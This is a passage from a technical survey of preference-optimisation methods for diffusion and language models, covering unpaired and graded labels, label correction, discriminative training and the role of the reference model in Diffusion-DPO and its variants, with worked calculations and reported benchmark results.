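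The method nevertheless did well on autoregressive models. In a dialogue task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 chose the method's responses over the dataset's preferred ones 57.0 per cent of the time, against 48.5 per cent for DPO, and the method's outputs were more diverse. Plain generalised KL only tied with DPO, and plain least squares reached 50.5 per cent. These win rates are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons each and a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, so only the largest of these differences means much. In summarisation the win rate rose from 47.0 to 61.0 per cent. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the new loss to SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7 to 55.9 per cent. *BSO* (2026) applies the same approach to safety training for language models.

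Kim, Bae and colleagues leave diffusion models to future work, and noise in the estimated ratios is likely to be an obstacle. DPO and BCE never give a sample a weight above 1, but the other members of the family contain powers of $R_\theta$, the exponential of a score. If the score of a pair is equally likely to be 6.6 too high or 6.6 too low, as in the earlier example based on LLaDA 1.5, the average estimate of $R_\theta$ is about 370 times too large. A diffusion version would need many more masked copies or noise samples per pair, or a limit on the weights.

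## Labels that are unpaired, graded or generated

Binary cross-entropy scores one sample at a time, so its two classes need not share prompts or come in equal numbers. A developer can train on likes and dislikes, or on real and generated images. Labels can also lie between 0 and 1, which is useful when people disagree or the label is a machine's estimate. The distribution the model should learn depends on what the label means.

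### Likes and dislikes

Ratings of single images are much easier to find online than comparisons between two images for the same prompt. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) introduces Diffusion-KTO, which learns from such ratings by adapting Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a language-model method. KTO is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

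Let $w=+1$ for a desirable image and $w=-1$ for an undesirable one. Diffusion-KTO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[U\big(w\,(\beta s_t-Q_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big],\qquad s_t=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

where $U$ is an increasing function, the utility, and $\beta$ multiplies the log ratio as in DPO. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026), which applies the loss to robot control, uses the same denoising errors as Diffusion-DPO and points out that a batch may contain only winners or only losers.

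The reference point $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models' denoising steps. Li and colleagues estimate this divergence by averaging log ratios over unrelated samples, and replace a negative average with zero because a KL divergence is never negative. The reference point is a moving threshold, so a desirable image counts as a gain only if its log ratio has risen by more than this average.

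With $U=\log\sigma$, the objective is binary cross-entropy with $Q_{\text{ref}}$ as the threshold. Li and colleagues also tried a convex utility and the sigmoid itself, which is convex for losses and concave for gains, as in prospect theory. The table shows the slope of each utility, which scales an image's contribution to the gradient. The argument $v=w(\beta s_t-Q_{\text{ref}})$ is negative when $\beta s_t$ is on the wrong side of $Q_{\text{ref}}$ for the image's label.

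| Utility $U(v)$ | $v=-4$ | $v=0$ | $v=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log\sigma(v)$, "loss-averse" | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| $-\log\sigma(-v)$, "risk-seeking" | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| $\sigma(v)$, used in Diffusion-KTO | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The sigmoid gives little weight to an image that the model places far on the wrong side of the threshold. This helps when the image is mislabelled, but when the label is correct, it weakens the training signal that would correct the model.

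The choice of utility also changes the optimum, as a short calculation (not in the paper) shows. Suppose an output appears in training with frequency $a$ as desirable and $b$ as undesirable, and treat $Q_{\text{ref}}$ as fixed. With $\log\sigma$, the best value of $\beta s_t-Q_{\text{ref}}$ is $\log(a/b)$, so the model should reweight the reference by $(a/b)^{1/\beta}$, up to normalisation. With the sigmoid, the expected utility is $b+(a-b)\,\sigma(\beta s_t-Q_{\text{ref}})$, which keeps rising as the log ratio grows if $a>b$, and as it falls if $a<b$. The more frequent label therefore determines the direction, however small the majority, and only normalisation and limited training keep the ratios finite.

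In a toy experiment with two-dimensional data, the loss-averse utility drove the model so far from the undesirable points that it missed the desirable ones too. The risk-seeking utility behaved much like SFT, and the sigmoid gave the best balance.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues split up the pairs in the Pick-a-Pic dataset. They counted an image as desirable if it had won at least one comparison, which gave 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images. A desirable image may therefore have beaten only a bad one. They drew 80 per cent of each batch from the desirable set, so a given desirable image appeared about 12 times as often as a given undesirable one.

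Human judges preferred images from the Diffusion-KTO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the original model's 75 per cent of the time, to the SFT model's 72 per cent and to the released Diffusion-DPO model's 69 per cent. The study collected only 300 responses, on 100 prompts. The lead over Diffusion-DPO was less consistent on automatic measures. Diffusion-KTO had the higher PickScore on 61.8 per cent of Pick-a-Pic prompts but on 52.7 per cent of prompts from PartiPrompts, another collection, where Diffusion-DPO did better on HPS v2. The Diffusion-KTO model also learned preferences that a developer might not want. A safety filter flagged 5.4 per cent of its images on Pick-a-Pic prompts, compared with 4.4 per cent of the original model's.

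### Unpaired labels for language models

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* applies the same idea to LLaDA 8B Instruct. Its method, ELBO-KTO, takes the difference between the two models' ELBO estimates as the log ratio $\hat s$ of an answer, using the same masked copies for both. KTO's usual reference point would require the model to generate many new answers, so ELBO-KTO uses the average of $\hat s$ over the current batch, $\bar s$. The loss for one answer is

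$$\lambda\Big(1-\sigma\big(\beta w(\hat s-\bar s)\big)\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ can differ between desirable and undesirable answers, and $\bar s$ contributes no gradient. In three training configurations, subtracting the average raised the win rate over the original model by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points.

The batch average takes less computation than other estimates of the KL divergence, but it also changes how the loss behaves. Lowering every log ratio in the batch by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, as it does in DPO. KTO's own threshold cannot fall below zero, so a general drop in likelihood would increase the loss on desirable answers. ELBO-KTO lacks this protection. It in effect compares each answer with answers to other prompts, so an answer may look good only because its prompt was easy.

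On kto-mix-14k, a dataset with about 13,500 labelled training examples, ELBO-KTO's answers won 65.9 per cent of comparisons with the original model's, counting a tie as half a win. On the larger UltraFeedback-Binary dataset they won 62.3 per cent. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and a second OpenAI model gave similar results. LLaDA 1.5 won 57.2 and 60.3 per cent on the same prompts, but it was trained on different data. ELBO-KTO's GSM8K score rose from 79.5 to 82.8 after training on UltraFeedback, while its HumanEval score did not change.

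Removing desirable examples hurt much more than removing undesirable ones. Imitating good answers may therefore explain much of the gain, but the experiments include no SFT model to show how much. They also don't compare paired and unpaired training on the same data. UltraFeedback, like Pick-a-Pic, consists of comparisons that the researchers split into separate labels, and kto-mix-14k is the unpaired counterpart of a DPO dataset. The results show that the losses work without the pairing, but they are weaker evidence about the likes and dislikes that real users leave, which depend on who chooses to rate what.

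### Labels between 0 and 1

Graded labels are useful for pairs as well, because DPO is itself a form of cross-entropy. Put the two samples in arbitrary order, $x^0$ and $x^1$, and let $m$ be $\beta$ times the log ratio of $x^1$ minus $\beta$ times that of $x^0$. If $y$ is the label for "$x^1$ is better", the loss is

$$\ell(m,y)=-y\log\sigma(m)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

Setting $y$ to 1 or 0 gives the ordinary DPO loss. The same formula works for a single sample if $m$ is that sample's logit and $y$ is the share of people who approve of it.

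The derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)-y$, which is zero when the predicted probability equals the label. For $y=0.75$ this happens at $m=\log 3\approx1.1$, but no finite $m$ gives a zero derivative for $y=1$. Because the loss is linear in $y$, three votes for $x^1$ and one for $x^0$ have the same average loss as a single label of 0.75. If the labels are the true shares of people's votes, training on them has the same optimum as DPO on individual votes.

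SmPO-Diffusion uses graded preferences differently. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, replace the probability of each image with a weighted geometric mean of both images' probabilities. After simplification, this only multiplies the DPO margin by a factor for each pair:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\gamma(2q-1)\,m\big)$$

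Here $m$ is the preferred image's score minus the other's, $\gamma$ is a constant, and $q$ is the estimated probability that people prefer the first image. A reward model, PickScore, determines the winner and $q$, so training needs no human labels. For an even pair, $q=0.5$ and the factor is zero. As $q$ approaches 0.5, the loss approaches $\log 2$ and its gradient approaches zero, although Lu and colleagues describe the loss itself as approaching zero.

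A pair with $q=0.75$ thus has half the scale of one with $q=1$, but its loss still falls as $m$ grows and has no minimum at $m=1.1$. SmPO-Diffusion slows learning on close pairs but sets no target value of $m$ for them. The label is also never close to certain, because Lu and colleagues rescale all PickScore values in the dataset to a range of width 1 before converting the difference into a probability, so $q$ cannot exceed 0.73. In practice, $q$ measures the size of the PickScore gap more than the share of people who would agree.

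Lu and colleagues also make the noisy images by running the deterministic sampler backwards from the finished image for a few steps and then refining the result, instead of adding random noise. This should bring the noisy states closer to the model's own paths. They report better scores than earlier methods and training 26 times faster than Diffusion-KTO. These results combine both changes, so they don't show how much the smoothing contributed.

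### Correcting machine-made labels

A machine's labels may be wrong in systematic ways, and collecting more of them does not fix this. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use a small set of human labels to correct a larger set of machine-made ones. Let $z$ be the human label for a pair and $\hat y$ the machine's. Their loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\ell(m,\hat y)\;+\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[\ell(m,z)-\ell(m,\hat y)\big]$$

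with $N$ pairs in total, $n$ of which have human labels. The opening sum trusts the machine everywhere. The correction then measures, on the pairs where both labels exist, how much this trust distorts the loss. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, the two terms that contain $\hat y$ cancel on average and only the loss on human labels remains. The optimum is therefore the one that DPO would have with human labels for every pair, even if the machine is often wrong.

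Because the loss is linear in the label, the correction is equivalent to giving each human-labelled pair the target

$$\hat y+\frac{N}{n}(z-\hat y)$$

With human labels on a quarter of the pairs, $N/n=4$. If the machine label is 0 and the human label is 1, the target is 4; if the machine label is 1 and the human label is 0, the target is −3. These targets are no longer probabilities. With a target of 4, the derivative $\sigma(m)-4$ always lies between −4 and −3, so the pair keeps pushing its margin up strongly, however large the margin becomes. The method relies on the other pairs, and on the network's limited ability to memorise single examples, to limit this growth.

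Pham and colleagues tested it on 5,000 image pairs, of which 1,250 kept their human labels. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL labelled the rest, and on a held-out sample it agreed with people just over 80 per cent of the time. They also tried CLIP, an older image–text model, which agreed with people about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The table gives average PickScore values on PartiPrompts.

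| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| DPO, 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |
| DPO, 1,250 human + 3,750 Qwen | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| DeDPO, 1,250 human + 3,750 Qwen | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| DPO, 1,250 human + 3,750 CLIP | 21.46 | 22.50 |
| DeDPO, 1,250 human + 3,750 CLIP | 21.90 | 22.57 |

For SDXL, the results match the theory. Good machine labels nearly close the gap to full human labelling, and useless ones neither help nor harm. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, CLIP's labels did almost as well as Qwen's and clearly better than the human labels alone. CLIP's labels are close to random and should add no information, so part of that gain probably has another cause, such as the larger gradients from the amplified targets. On a second dataset, HPDv2, DeDPO beat DPO with the same Qwen labels by only 0.03 for SDXL and trailed it by 0.03 for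 Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Real and generated images

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, use labels that have nothing to do with preference. Label 1 means that an image comes from the training data, and label 0 that the reference model generated it. With $s(x)=\log\big(p_\theta(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$ as the classifier's logit, the loss of Direct Discriminative Optimization (DDO) is

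$$-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log\sigma(s(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log(1-\sigma(s(x)))\big]$$

The optimum is $p_\theta=p_{\text{data}}$, by the classifier argument for density ratios. The normalisation problem of the Apple loss does not arise, because the second class actually consists of samples from the reference model.

Ordinary training has the same optimum, so DDO can only help a model that cannot reach that optimum. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises a model for giving any training image a very low probability, so a network of limited size spreads its probability too widely, including over poor images. DDO also trains on the model's own output and lowers the probability of images the model generates too often.

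The log-likelihood of an image can run into the thousands, where the sigmoid is flat. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply $s$ by a factor $\beta$, usually between 0.01 and 0.1, and give the generated images a weight $\alpha$. For diffusion models they replace $s$ with a weighted difference of denoising errors at one noise level, using Jensen's inequality as in Diffusion-DPO. The factor $\beta$ moves the optimum. For a suitable $\alpha$ it becomes

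$$p_\theta\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

which overshoots the data when $\beta<1$. Suppose that the reference generates A and B equally often and that 60 per cent of the data are A. The optimal share of A is then 60 per cent with $\beta=1$, 69 per cent with $\beta=0.5$ and 98 per cent with $\beta=0.1$.

### Repeated rounds with a new reference

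Zheng and colleagues therefore train in short rounds. After each round, the best model so far becomes the new reference and generates 50,000 new images for the next. If the reference matched the data distribution, the formula would give $p_\theta=p_{\text{data}}$ for any $\beta$, so the data distribution should be a fixed point of the process. But the process would not converge to it if each round ran to its optimum. With $\beta=0.1$, the error in the log-density would change sign and grow ninefold each round, apart from normalisation, so early stopping is essential to the method.

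The table shows FID scores, where lower is better, for the diffusion models EDM and EDM2.

| Dataset and model | Before | After DDO | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no class labels (EDM) | 1.97 | 1.38 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, with class labels (EDM) | 1.85 | 1.30 | 16 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels (EDM2-S) | 1.60 | 0.97 | 24 |
| ImageNet, 512 × 512 pixels (EDM2-L) | 1.96 | 1.26 | 28 |

Much of the improvement came early. Three rounds brought the small ImageNet model to 1.31, slightly better than a model four times its size. On CIFAR-10, continuing the original training gave no improvement, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

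The search for good settings took a lot of compute, though. Zheng and colleagues describe each round as less than 1 per cent of pretraining, but in every round they tried different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on about 20 machines with eight GPUs each. If each machine completed one run, the 24 rounds for the small ImageNet model processed nearly three times as many images as pretraining did. They also chose which model to keep by its FID, the same measure they report, which probably makes the final scores look somewhat better than they should. A better FID means the images resemble the dataset more closely, not necessarily that people like them more.

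The "real" class can also come from another model. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write several tokens per step. Label 1 marks text that the original model produced slowly, one token at a time, and label 0 marks text from a recent copy of the fast model, so at the optimum the fast model matches the slow model's distribution. With four tokens per step, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 16.8 per cent on four mathematics and programming tests before training. Training it to imitate the slow model raised the average to 38.8 per cent, and training with the DDO loss instead raised it to 43.2 per cent.

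## Whether to freeze, update or remove the reference model

Most preference methods for diffusion models keep a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference throughout training. Direct Discriminative Optimization instead replaces its reference model after every round. Some newer methods update the reference to track the model being trained, remove it, or use it during sampling. Whether these changes help depends on what the reference does in the loss.

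### What the reference contributes

The reference model sets the zero point of the implicit reward, since an output scores above zero only if the trained model makes it more likely than the reference does. It also cancels the difficulty that both networks share, as in the worked example for Diffusion-DPO. The reference also discourages drift, and the gradient of Diffusion-DPO shows how. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, derive it in a form equivalent to

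$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa\,\sigma(\kappa M)\,\nabla(d^w_\theta-d^l_\theta)\big],\qquad M=(d^w_\theta-d^w_{\text{ref}})-(d^l_\theta-d^l_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference's errors appear only in $M$, so they affect the size of a pair's gradient but not its direction. With $\kappa=2{,}500$, as in the earlier worked example, the weight $\sigma(\kappa M)$ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.18 at $M=-0.0006$ and below 0.01 at $M=-0.002$. A pair therefore almost stops contributing once the gap between its two errors has shifted by 0.002, or about 1 per cent of an error of 0.2.

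Simply deleting the reference's errors would break this mechanism. A pair's weight would be practically zero from the start if the preferred image's error happened to be 0.1 lower than the other image's, and would stay at 1 through almost any length of training if it were 0.1 higher. Which pairs the model learned from would then depend on how difficult the images were.

### A penalty that the pairs do not enforce

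DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but its loss has no KL term. The reference model can reduce a pair's weight but never make it negative, so a pair labelled only once never pulls the model back towards the reference. In theory, that pull comes from disagreement between raters. If each pair has a single label, a flexible enough model can keep widening the margin at any value of beta.

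The loss also does not depend on the probabilities of outputs that appear in no pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, but the dataset compares only A and B, and people prefer A three times out of four. With $\beta=1$, both trained models below have the lowest possible DPO loss.

| | A | B | C | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
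| First trained model | 67.5% | 22.5% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Second trained model | 3% | 1% | 96% | 2.05 |

The second model almost always generates an output that nobody has judged. If the reference gave C a probability of one in a million, the divergence could exceed 13 without changing the loss. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) makes the general point that such losses apply the KL penalty only to the data distribution, so the true divergence can be unbounded. DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the learned reward is accurate for every possible output, which finite data cannot ensure.

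*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) expands the DPO loss around zero. For a pair with score $u$, the loss is approximately $\log 2-u/2+u^2/8$. The linear term favours the preferred sample, and the squared term acts as the regulariser. But the squared term applies only to pairs in the dataset, and reducing it need not reduce the KL divergence from the reference model. The approximation also has a minimum at $u=2$, whereas the actual loss keeps falling as $u$ increases.

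*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training language models with DPO on dialogue preferences significantly reduced their scores on unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics, while a method with an explicit reference penalty preserved them. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) likewise argues that the KL term does not prevent overoptimisation, in which a language model exploits errors in what it has learned about preferences.

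A frozen reference does not replace early stopping in Diffusion-DPO, as Jiang, Wen and Liu show with a small experiment in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*. They trained a model on points in eight clusters, marked four clusters as preferred and applied Diffusion-DPO with a frozen reference. With beta at 0.5, 1 and 3, longer training led to varying degrees of collapse and imbalance between clusters.

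### The cost of a frozen copy

The reference model needs no gradients or optimiser state, but its weights occupy memory and it must process both noisy images in each preference pair at every training step. Language-model developers can compute the reference's log-probabilities once and store them, but diffusion training draws fresh noise each time, so stored denoising errors would be of little use.

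In *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared Diffusion-DPO with their own method, MaPO, which has no reference model, on SDXL with four A100 GPUs. Diffusion-DPO took 17 per cent more time and used 21 per cent more peak memory at the same batch size. The largest batch that fitted on each GPU was 4 pairs for Diffusion-DPO and 16 for MaPO. For a developer with limited hardware, the smaller batch may matter more than the extra time.

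### Updating the reference during training

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* that ordinary Diffusion-DPO explores too little and stays too close to the pretrained model. Their argument is compatible with the collapse described above, since each pair loses most of its weight after small changes to the model but continues to influence training.

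Their remedy is to copy the trained model into the reference every $\tau$ steps, with $\tau$ equal to 16, 32 or 64. Once the reference's distance from the pretrained model exceeds a limit $\delta$ (0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.002 for SDXL), they freeze the reference and continue training against the frozen copy.

The distance is only a rough substitute for a KL divergence. A true divergence would require samples from the reference model, whereas Kang and colleagues compare the two models' denoising errors on a few preferred images from the training batch. The reference could therefore change a great deal on other images without triggering the limit. The estimate can also be negative, so in an earlier version of the paper, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) take its absolute value. They also consider adding a second KL penalty to the trained model itself, but reject it because it could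 restrict exploration again.

The table gives average scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts. ImageReward is another automatic measure of preference.

| Training method | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, frozen reference | 21.36 | 27.19 | 0.32 |
| Learning rate five times higher | 19.75 | 24.95 | −0.39 |
| Beta reduced from 5,000 to 1,000 | 21.26 | 27.16 | 0.23 |
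| Reference reset to the pretrained model at the limit | 21.50 | 27.16 | 0.38 |
| Reference updated, then frozen at the limit | 21.88 | 27.63 | 0.58 |
| The same, with more weight on high noise levels | 21.93 | 27.84 | 0.65 |

The reference update accounts for most of the gain. The limit is necessary because frequent updates without it made the denoising errors grow until image quality fell sharply. In TR-DPO, the language-model method that inspired the idea, updates instead tend to return the reward margin to zero, according to Kang and colleagues.

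The benefit may be specific to Diffusion-DPO. An earlier version of Kang and colleagues' paper adds the full method, including the change to the noise levels, to three losses and reports win rates against Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over five automatic measures. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-DPO rose from 69.4 to 78.8 per cent, Diffusion-KTO from 74.2 to 75.3 and DSPO from 76.9 to 77.5. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images reached 76.8 per cent, so the full method mostly brings Diffusion-DPO up to the level of alternatives that already did well.

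### A moving average

Linear-DPO changes the reference gradually. After every step, it replaces the reference's parameters with a weighted average of their old values and those of the trained model:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\gamma\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta$$

The decay $\gamma$ gives the reference model a memory of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and setting $\gamma=1$ freezes it. Li, Xu and colleagues compared several values of $\gamma$ using PickScore.

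| Decay $\gamma$ | Approximate memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | Worse than a frozen reference |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | Worse than a frozen reference |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | Best |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | No further improvement |

Doubling the moving average's memory from 100 to 200 steps thus took it from harmful to the best setting tried. Either the useful range is narrow or the differences are partly noise, and we can't tell which from one automatic score. Linear-DPO also uses a different utility function, with which the model keeps learning from pairs it already ranks correctly, so the best decay for ordinary DPO may be different.

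### What the KL penalty means when the reference moves

Suppose that each round of training reaches its optimum before the trained model becomes the new reference. The first round multiplies the original distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the second multiplies the result by the same factor. After $n$ rounds, the model is

$$p_n(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{n\,r(c,x)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum of ordinary DPO with the original reference and a beta $n$ times smaller. In the earlier example of two outputs, ten rounds with $\beta=1$ therefore have the same effect as one round with $\beta=0.1$, which makes the better output almost certain. The penalty limits how much the model changes in each round, but the total distance from the pretrained model depends on the number of rounds. As the number of rounds grows without limit, the probability of every output except those with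 the highest reward approaches zero.

In Kang and colleagues' experiment, lowering beta did not work as well, although by this argument it should have. Their rounds of 16 to 64 steps are probably far too short to reach an optimum, so the benefit of updating the reference more likely comes from the path training takes. Copying the model into the reference resets the weight of every pair to 0.5, so pairs that had almost stopped contributing start to contribute again. This helps if the model still has something to learn from them, but it also restores the influence of mislabelled pairs.

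Freezing the reference model gives beta a fixed meaning and requires no update interval, distance limit or decay. If a developer updates the reference, Kang and colleagues' limit seems safer than an unrestricted moving average because it eventually restores a fixed point of comparison. With a moving average, someone has to stop training in time, and Li, Xu and colleagues selected their best checkpoint for evaluation.

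### Reference mismatch

Hong and colleagues object to the reference model for a different reason, *reference mismatch*, by which they mean a large divergence between it and the preference data. This happens, for example, when a developer wants cartoons from a model that mostly makes photographs.

An earlier version of their paper, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), explains the difficulty by rearranging the DPO comparison. DPO rewards a model when

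$$\log p_\theta(x_w\mid c)-\log p_\theta(x_l\mid c)\;>\;\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_w\mid c)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_l\mid c)$$

If the reference model assigns the preferred image a much lower probability than the rejected one, the right-hand side is very negative, and the trained model can satisfy the condition while still assigning the rejected image a higher probability. Suppose the reference gives a preferred cartoon a log-probability of −120 and a rejected photograph −100, and training changes the log-probabilities to −118 and −102. With $\beta=1$, the DPO loss is only 0.018, but the photograph is still about nine million times as likely as the cartoon.

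This result is consistent with the objective behind DPO, under which a modest human preference leads to a modest reweighting of the reference model. It is a failure only if the developer wants to imitate the preferred images. Hong and colleagues instead attribute the result to an assumption that the pairs come from the optimal model. DPO's derivation doesn't need this assumption, because its optimum depends only on how often one output beats another. With limited data, however, the origin of the pairs matters, because the pairs determine which outputs the loss constrains.

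### MaPO

Margin-aware preference optimisation (MaPO) removes the reference and combines supervised fine-tuning with a ranking term. With $d_w$ and $d_l$ for the trained model's denoising errors on the two images, its loss is

$$d_w-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\phi(d_w)-\phi(d_l)\big),\qquad \phi(d)=\left(\frac{d}{e^{d}-1}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is an exponent unrelated to any KL penalty. $\phi$ is close to 1 for a tiny error and approaches 0 as the error grows, so making the rejected image ever harder to denoise improves the objective by only a limited amount. Since $\phi(d_w)-\phi(d_l)$ lies between −1 and 1, differences in difficulty can't saturate the sigmoid either.

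Differentiating the loss shows that the ranking term's push away from a rejected image is never more than 37 per cent as strong as the supervised push towards the preferred one. This push weakens as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta=128$, the lowest value that Hong and colleagues show for personalisation, an error of 0.2 gives $\phi\approx0.000002$, so the ranking term matters only where errors are very small. Hong and colleagues deliberately use larger values of $\beta$ when the mismatch is large, to put more emphasis on imitation.

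MaPO was tested on SDXL in five tasks: general preferences, representation of East Asian culture, safe generation, cartoon style and personalisation, which teaches the model a particular subject from a few pictures. The mismatch, measured by how similar SDXL's own images were to the training images, was smallest for general preferences and largest for personalisation.

Another image generator supplied the training pairs for the culture, safety and style tasks, and two vision–language models filtered the pairs and later scored the results. MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO grew from culture to safety to style, as the mismatch increased. In the safety task, where the rejected images were the unsafe ones, MaPO's score kept improving with more pairs, while the score for supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use the rejected images, gradually worsened. Three tasks are weak evidence of a trend, particularly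 when similar models were used to filter the data and score the results.

In personalisation, MaPO, which has no reference model, scored 89.5 for similarity to the target subject. The standard method, DreamBooth, scored 84.7, and Direct Consistency Optimization, which keeps a reference, scored 89.1. A reference wasn't necessary here, but it did little harm, even though this task had the greatest mismatch between the reference and the training data.

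For general preferences, the evidence favours keeping the reference model. In Hong and colleagues' own test, MaPO and Diffusion-DPO tied on PickScore and almost tied on HPS, though MaPO had a higher aesthetic score. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Li, Xu and colleagues measured a PickScore of 22.32 for MaPO, 22.71 for Diffusion-DPO and 22.29 for the original SDXL. In a study by Jiang, Wen and Liu, 20 people chose their favourites among images from six systems for 55 prompts. They chose MaPO's image 17.9 per cent of the time, Diffusion-DPO's 29.5 per cent and the original model's 18.9 per cent. However, the 2024 version of the MaPO paper reports the reverse order on the public Imgsys leaderboard, with MaPO seventh and Diffusion-DPO twentieth.

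Removing the reference model makes most sense when teaching the diffusion model a style or subject it rarely produces, or when memory is limited. For general improvements to a model whose images resemble the training pairs, a frozen reference seems worth the memory it uses.

### Using the base model during sampling

Jiang, Wen and Liu keep the original model and combine it with the fine-tuned one at every denoising step. They borrow the idea from classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in which the sampler compares predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Their preference-guided diffusion (PGD) does the same with preference training:

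$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{ref}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}}-\epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

The predictions of the original and fine-tuned models can be combined using a weight $w$, where $w=0$ gives the original model, $w=1$ gives the fine-tuned one, and larger values extrapolate beyond it. If the same combination held exactly for finished images, it would sample from a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(p_{\text{DPO}}/p_{\text{ref}})^w$. For an ideal DPO model, this is equivalent to training with beta divided by $w$, so a user could choose the strength of the penalty after training. In practice, combining predictions at each noise level only approximates that distribution of final images.

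PGD still trains its DPO model against a frozen reference. A second version, contrastive PGD (cPGD), uses the base model itself only during sampling. It fine-tunes one copy of the base model on preferred images and another on rejected images. It then subtracts the second copy's prediction from the first's, multiplies the difference by $w$, and adds the result to the base model's prediction. With $w=1$, its approximate target is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}\,p_w/p_l$, which has the same form as the unrestricted optimum of Apple's BCE loss.

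The table gives win rates against the original model, averaged over six automatic measures and two sets of prompts.

| Method | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 65.2% | 63.8% |
| PGD | 70.3% | 63.7% |
| cPGD | 70.8% | 68.8% |

PGD brought no gain on the smaller model. In the human study on SDXL, participants selected PGD's images 45.5 per cent of the time and cPGD's 33.0 per cent. Jiang, Wen and Liu caution that letting people choose several images may have favoured PGD's more distinctive style. The Diffusion-DPO model they compared against was an existing release trained with a much higher effective learning rate than their own models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guidance.

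The main drawback is that generation takes twice as long with PGD and three times as long with cPGD. Applying cPGD to only the first 10 of 50 steps reduces the time to 1.4 times the original but lowers the PickScore win rate from 79.1 to 70.2 per cent.

Merging the models' parameters avoids having to run both models at sampling time. Jiang, Wen and Liu took the change that DPO training made to SDXL's parameters, multiplied it by six and added it to the original model. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, this single network averaged a 76.9 per cent win rate, compared with 69.4 per cent for PGD with both models. They chose the factor of six after trying several values, which may have inflated the win rate. Even so, much of PGD's benefit may come from moving further in the direction that DPO found, and a user may not need the base model at sampling time to obtain it.

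## How the loss can make preferred samples worse

Diffusion-DPO lowers its loss by widening the gap between the model's denoising errors on the preferred and rejected images, and this can happen even as the model gets worse at denoising both. Researchers have seen this in image and video models, and language models show a similar effect. Some proposed remedies hold back part of each update, while another keeps the updates going for longer.

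### Descent on one error and ascent on the other

The direction of a pair's update depends only on the gradients of the trained model's two errors, $g_w=\nabla d^w_\theta$ and $g_l=\nabla d^l_\theta$. A step of size $\eta$ on one pair changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\kappa\,\sigma(\kappa M)\,(g_w-g_l)$$

The $g_w$ term performs gradient descent on the preferred image's error, as in supervised fine-tuning. The $g_l$ term has the opposite sign, so it performs gradient ascent on the rejected image's error. The sigmoid and the scale $\kappa$ (the product of beta, the number of steps and any step weight) multiply both terms equally.

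One network makes both predictions, so each term also affects the other image. Leaving out the common factor, a small step changes the errors by approximately

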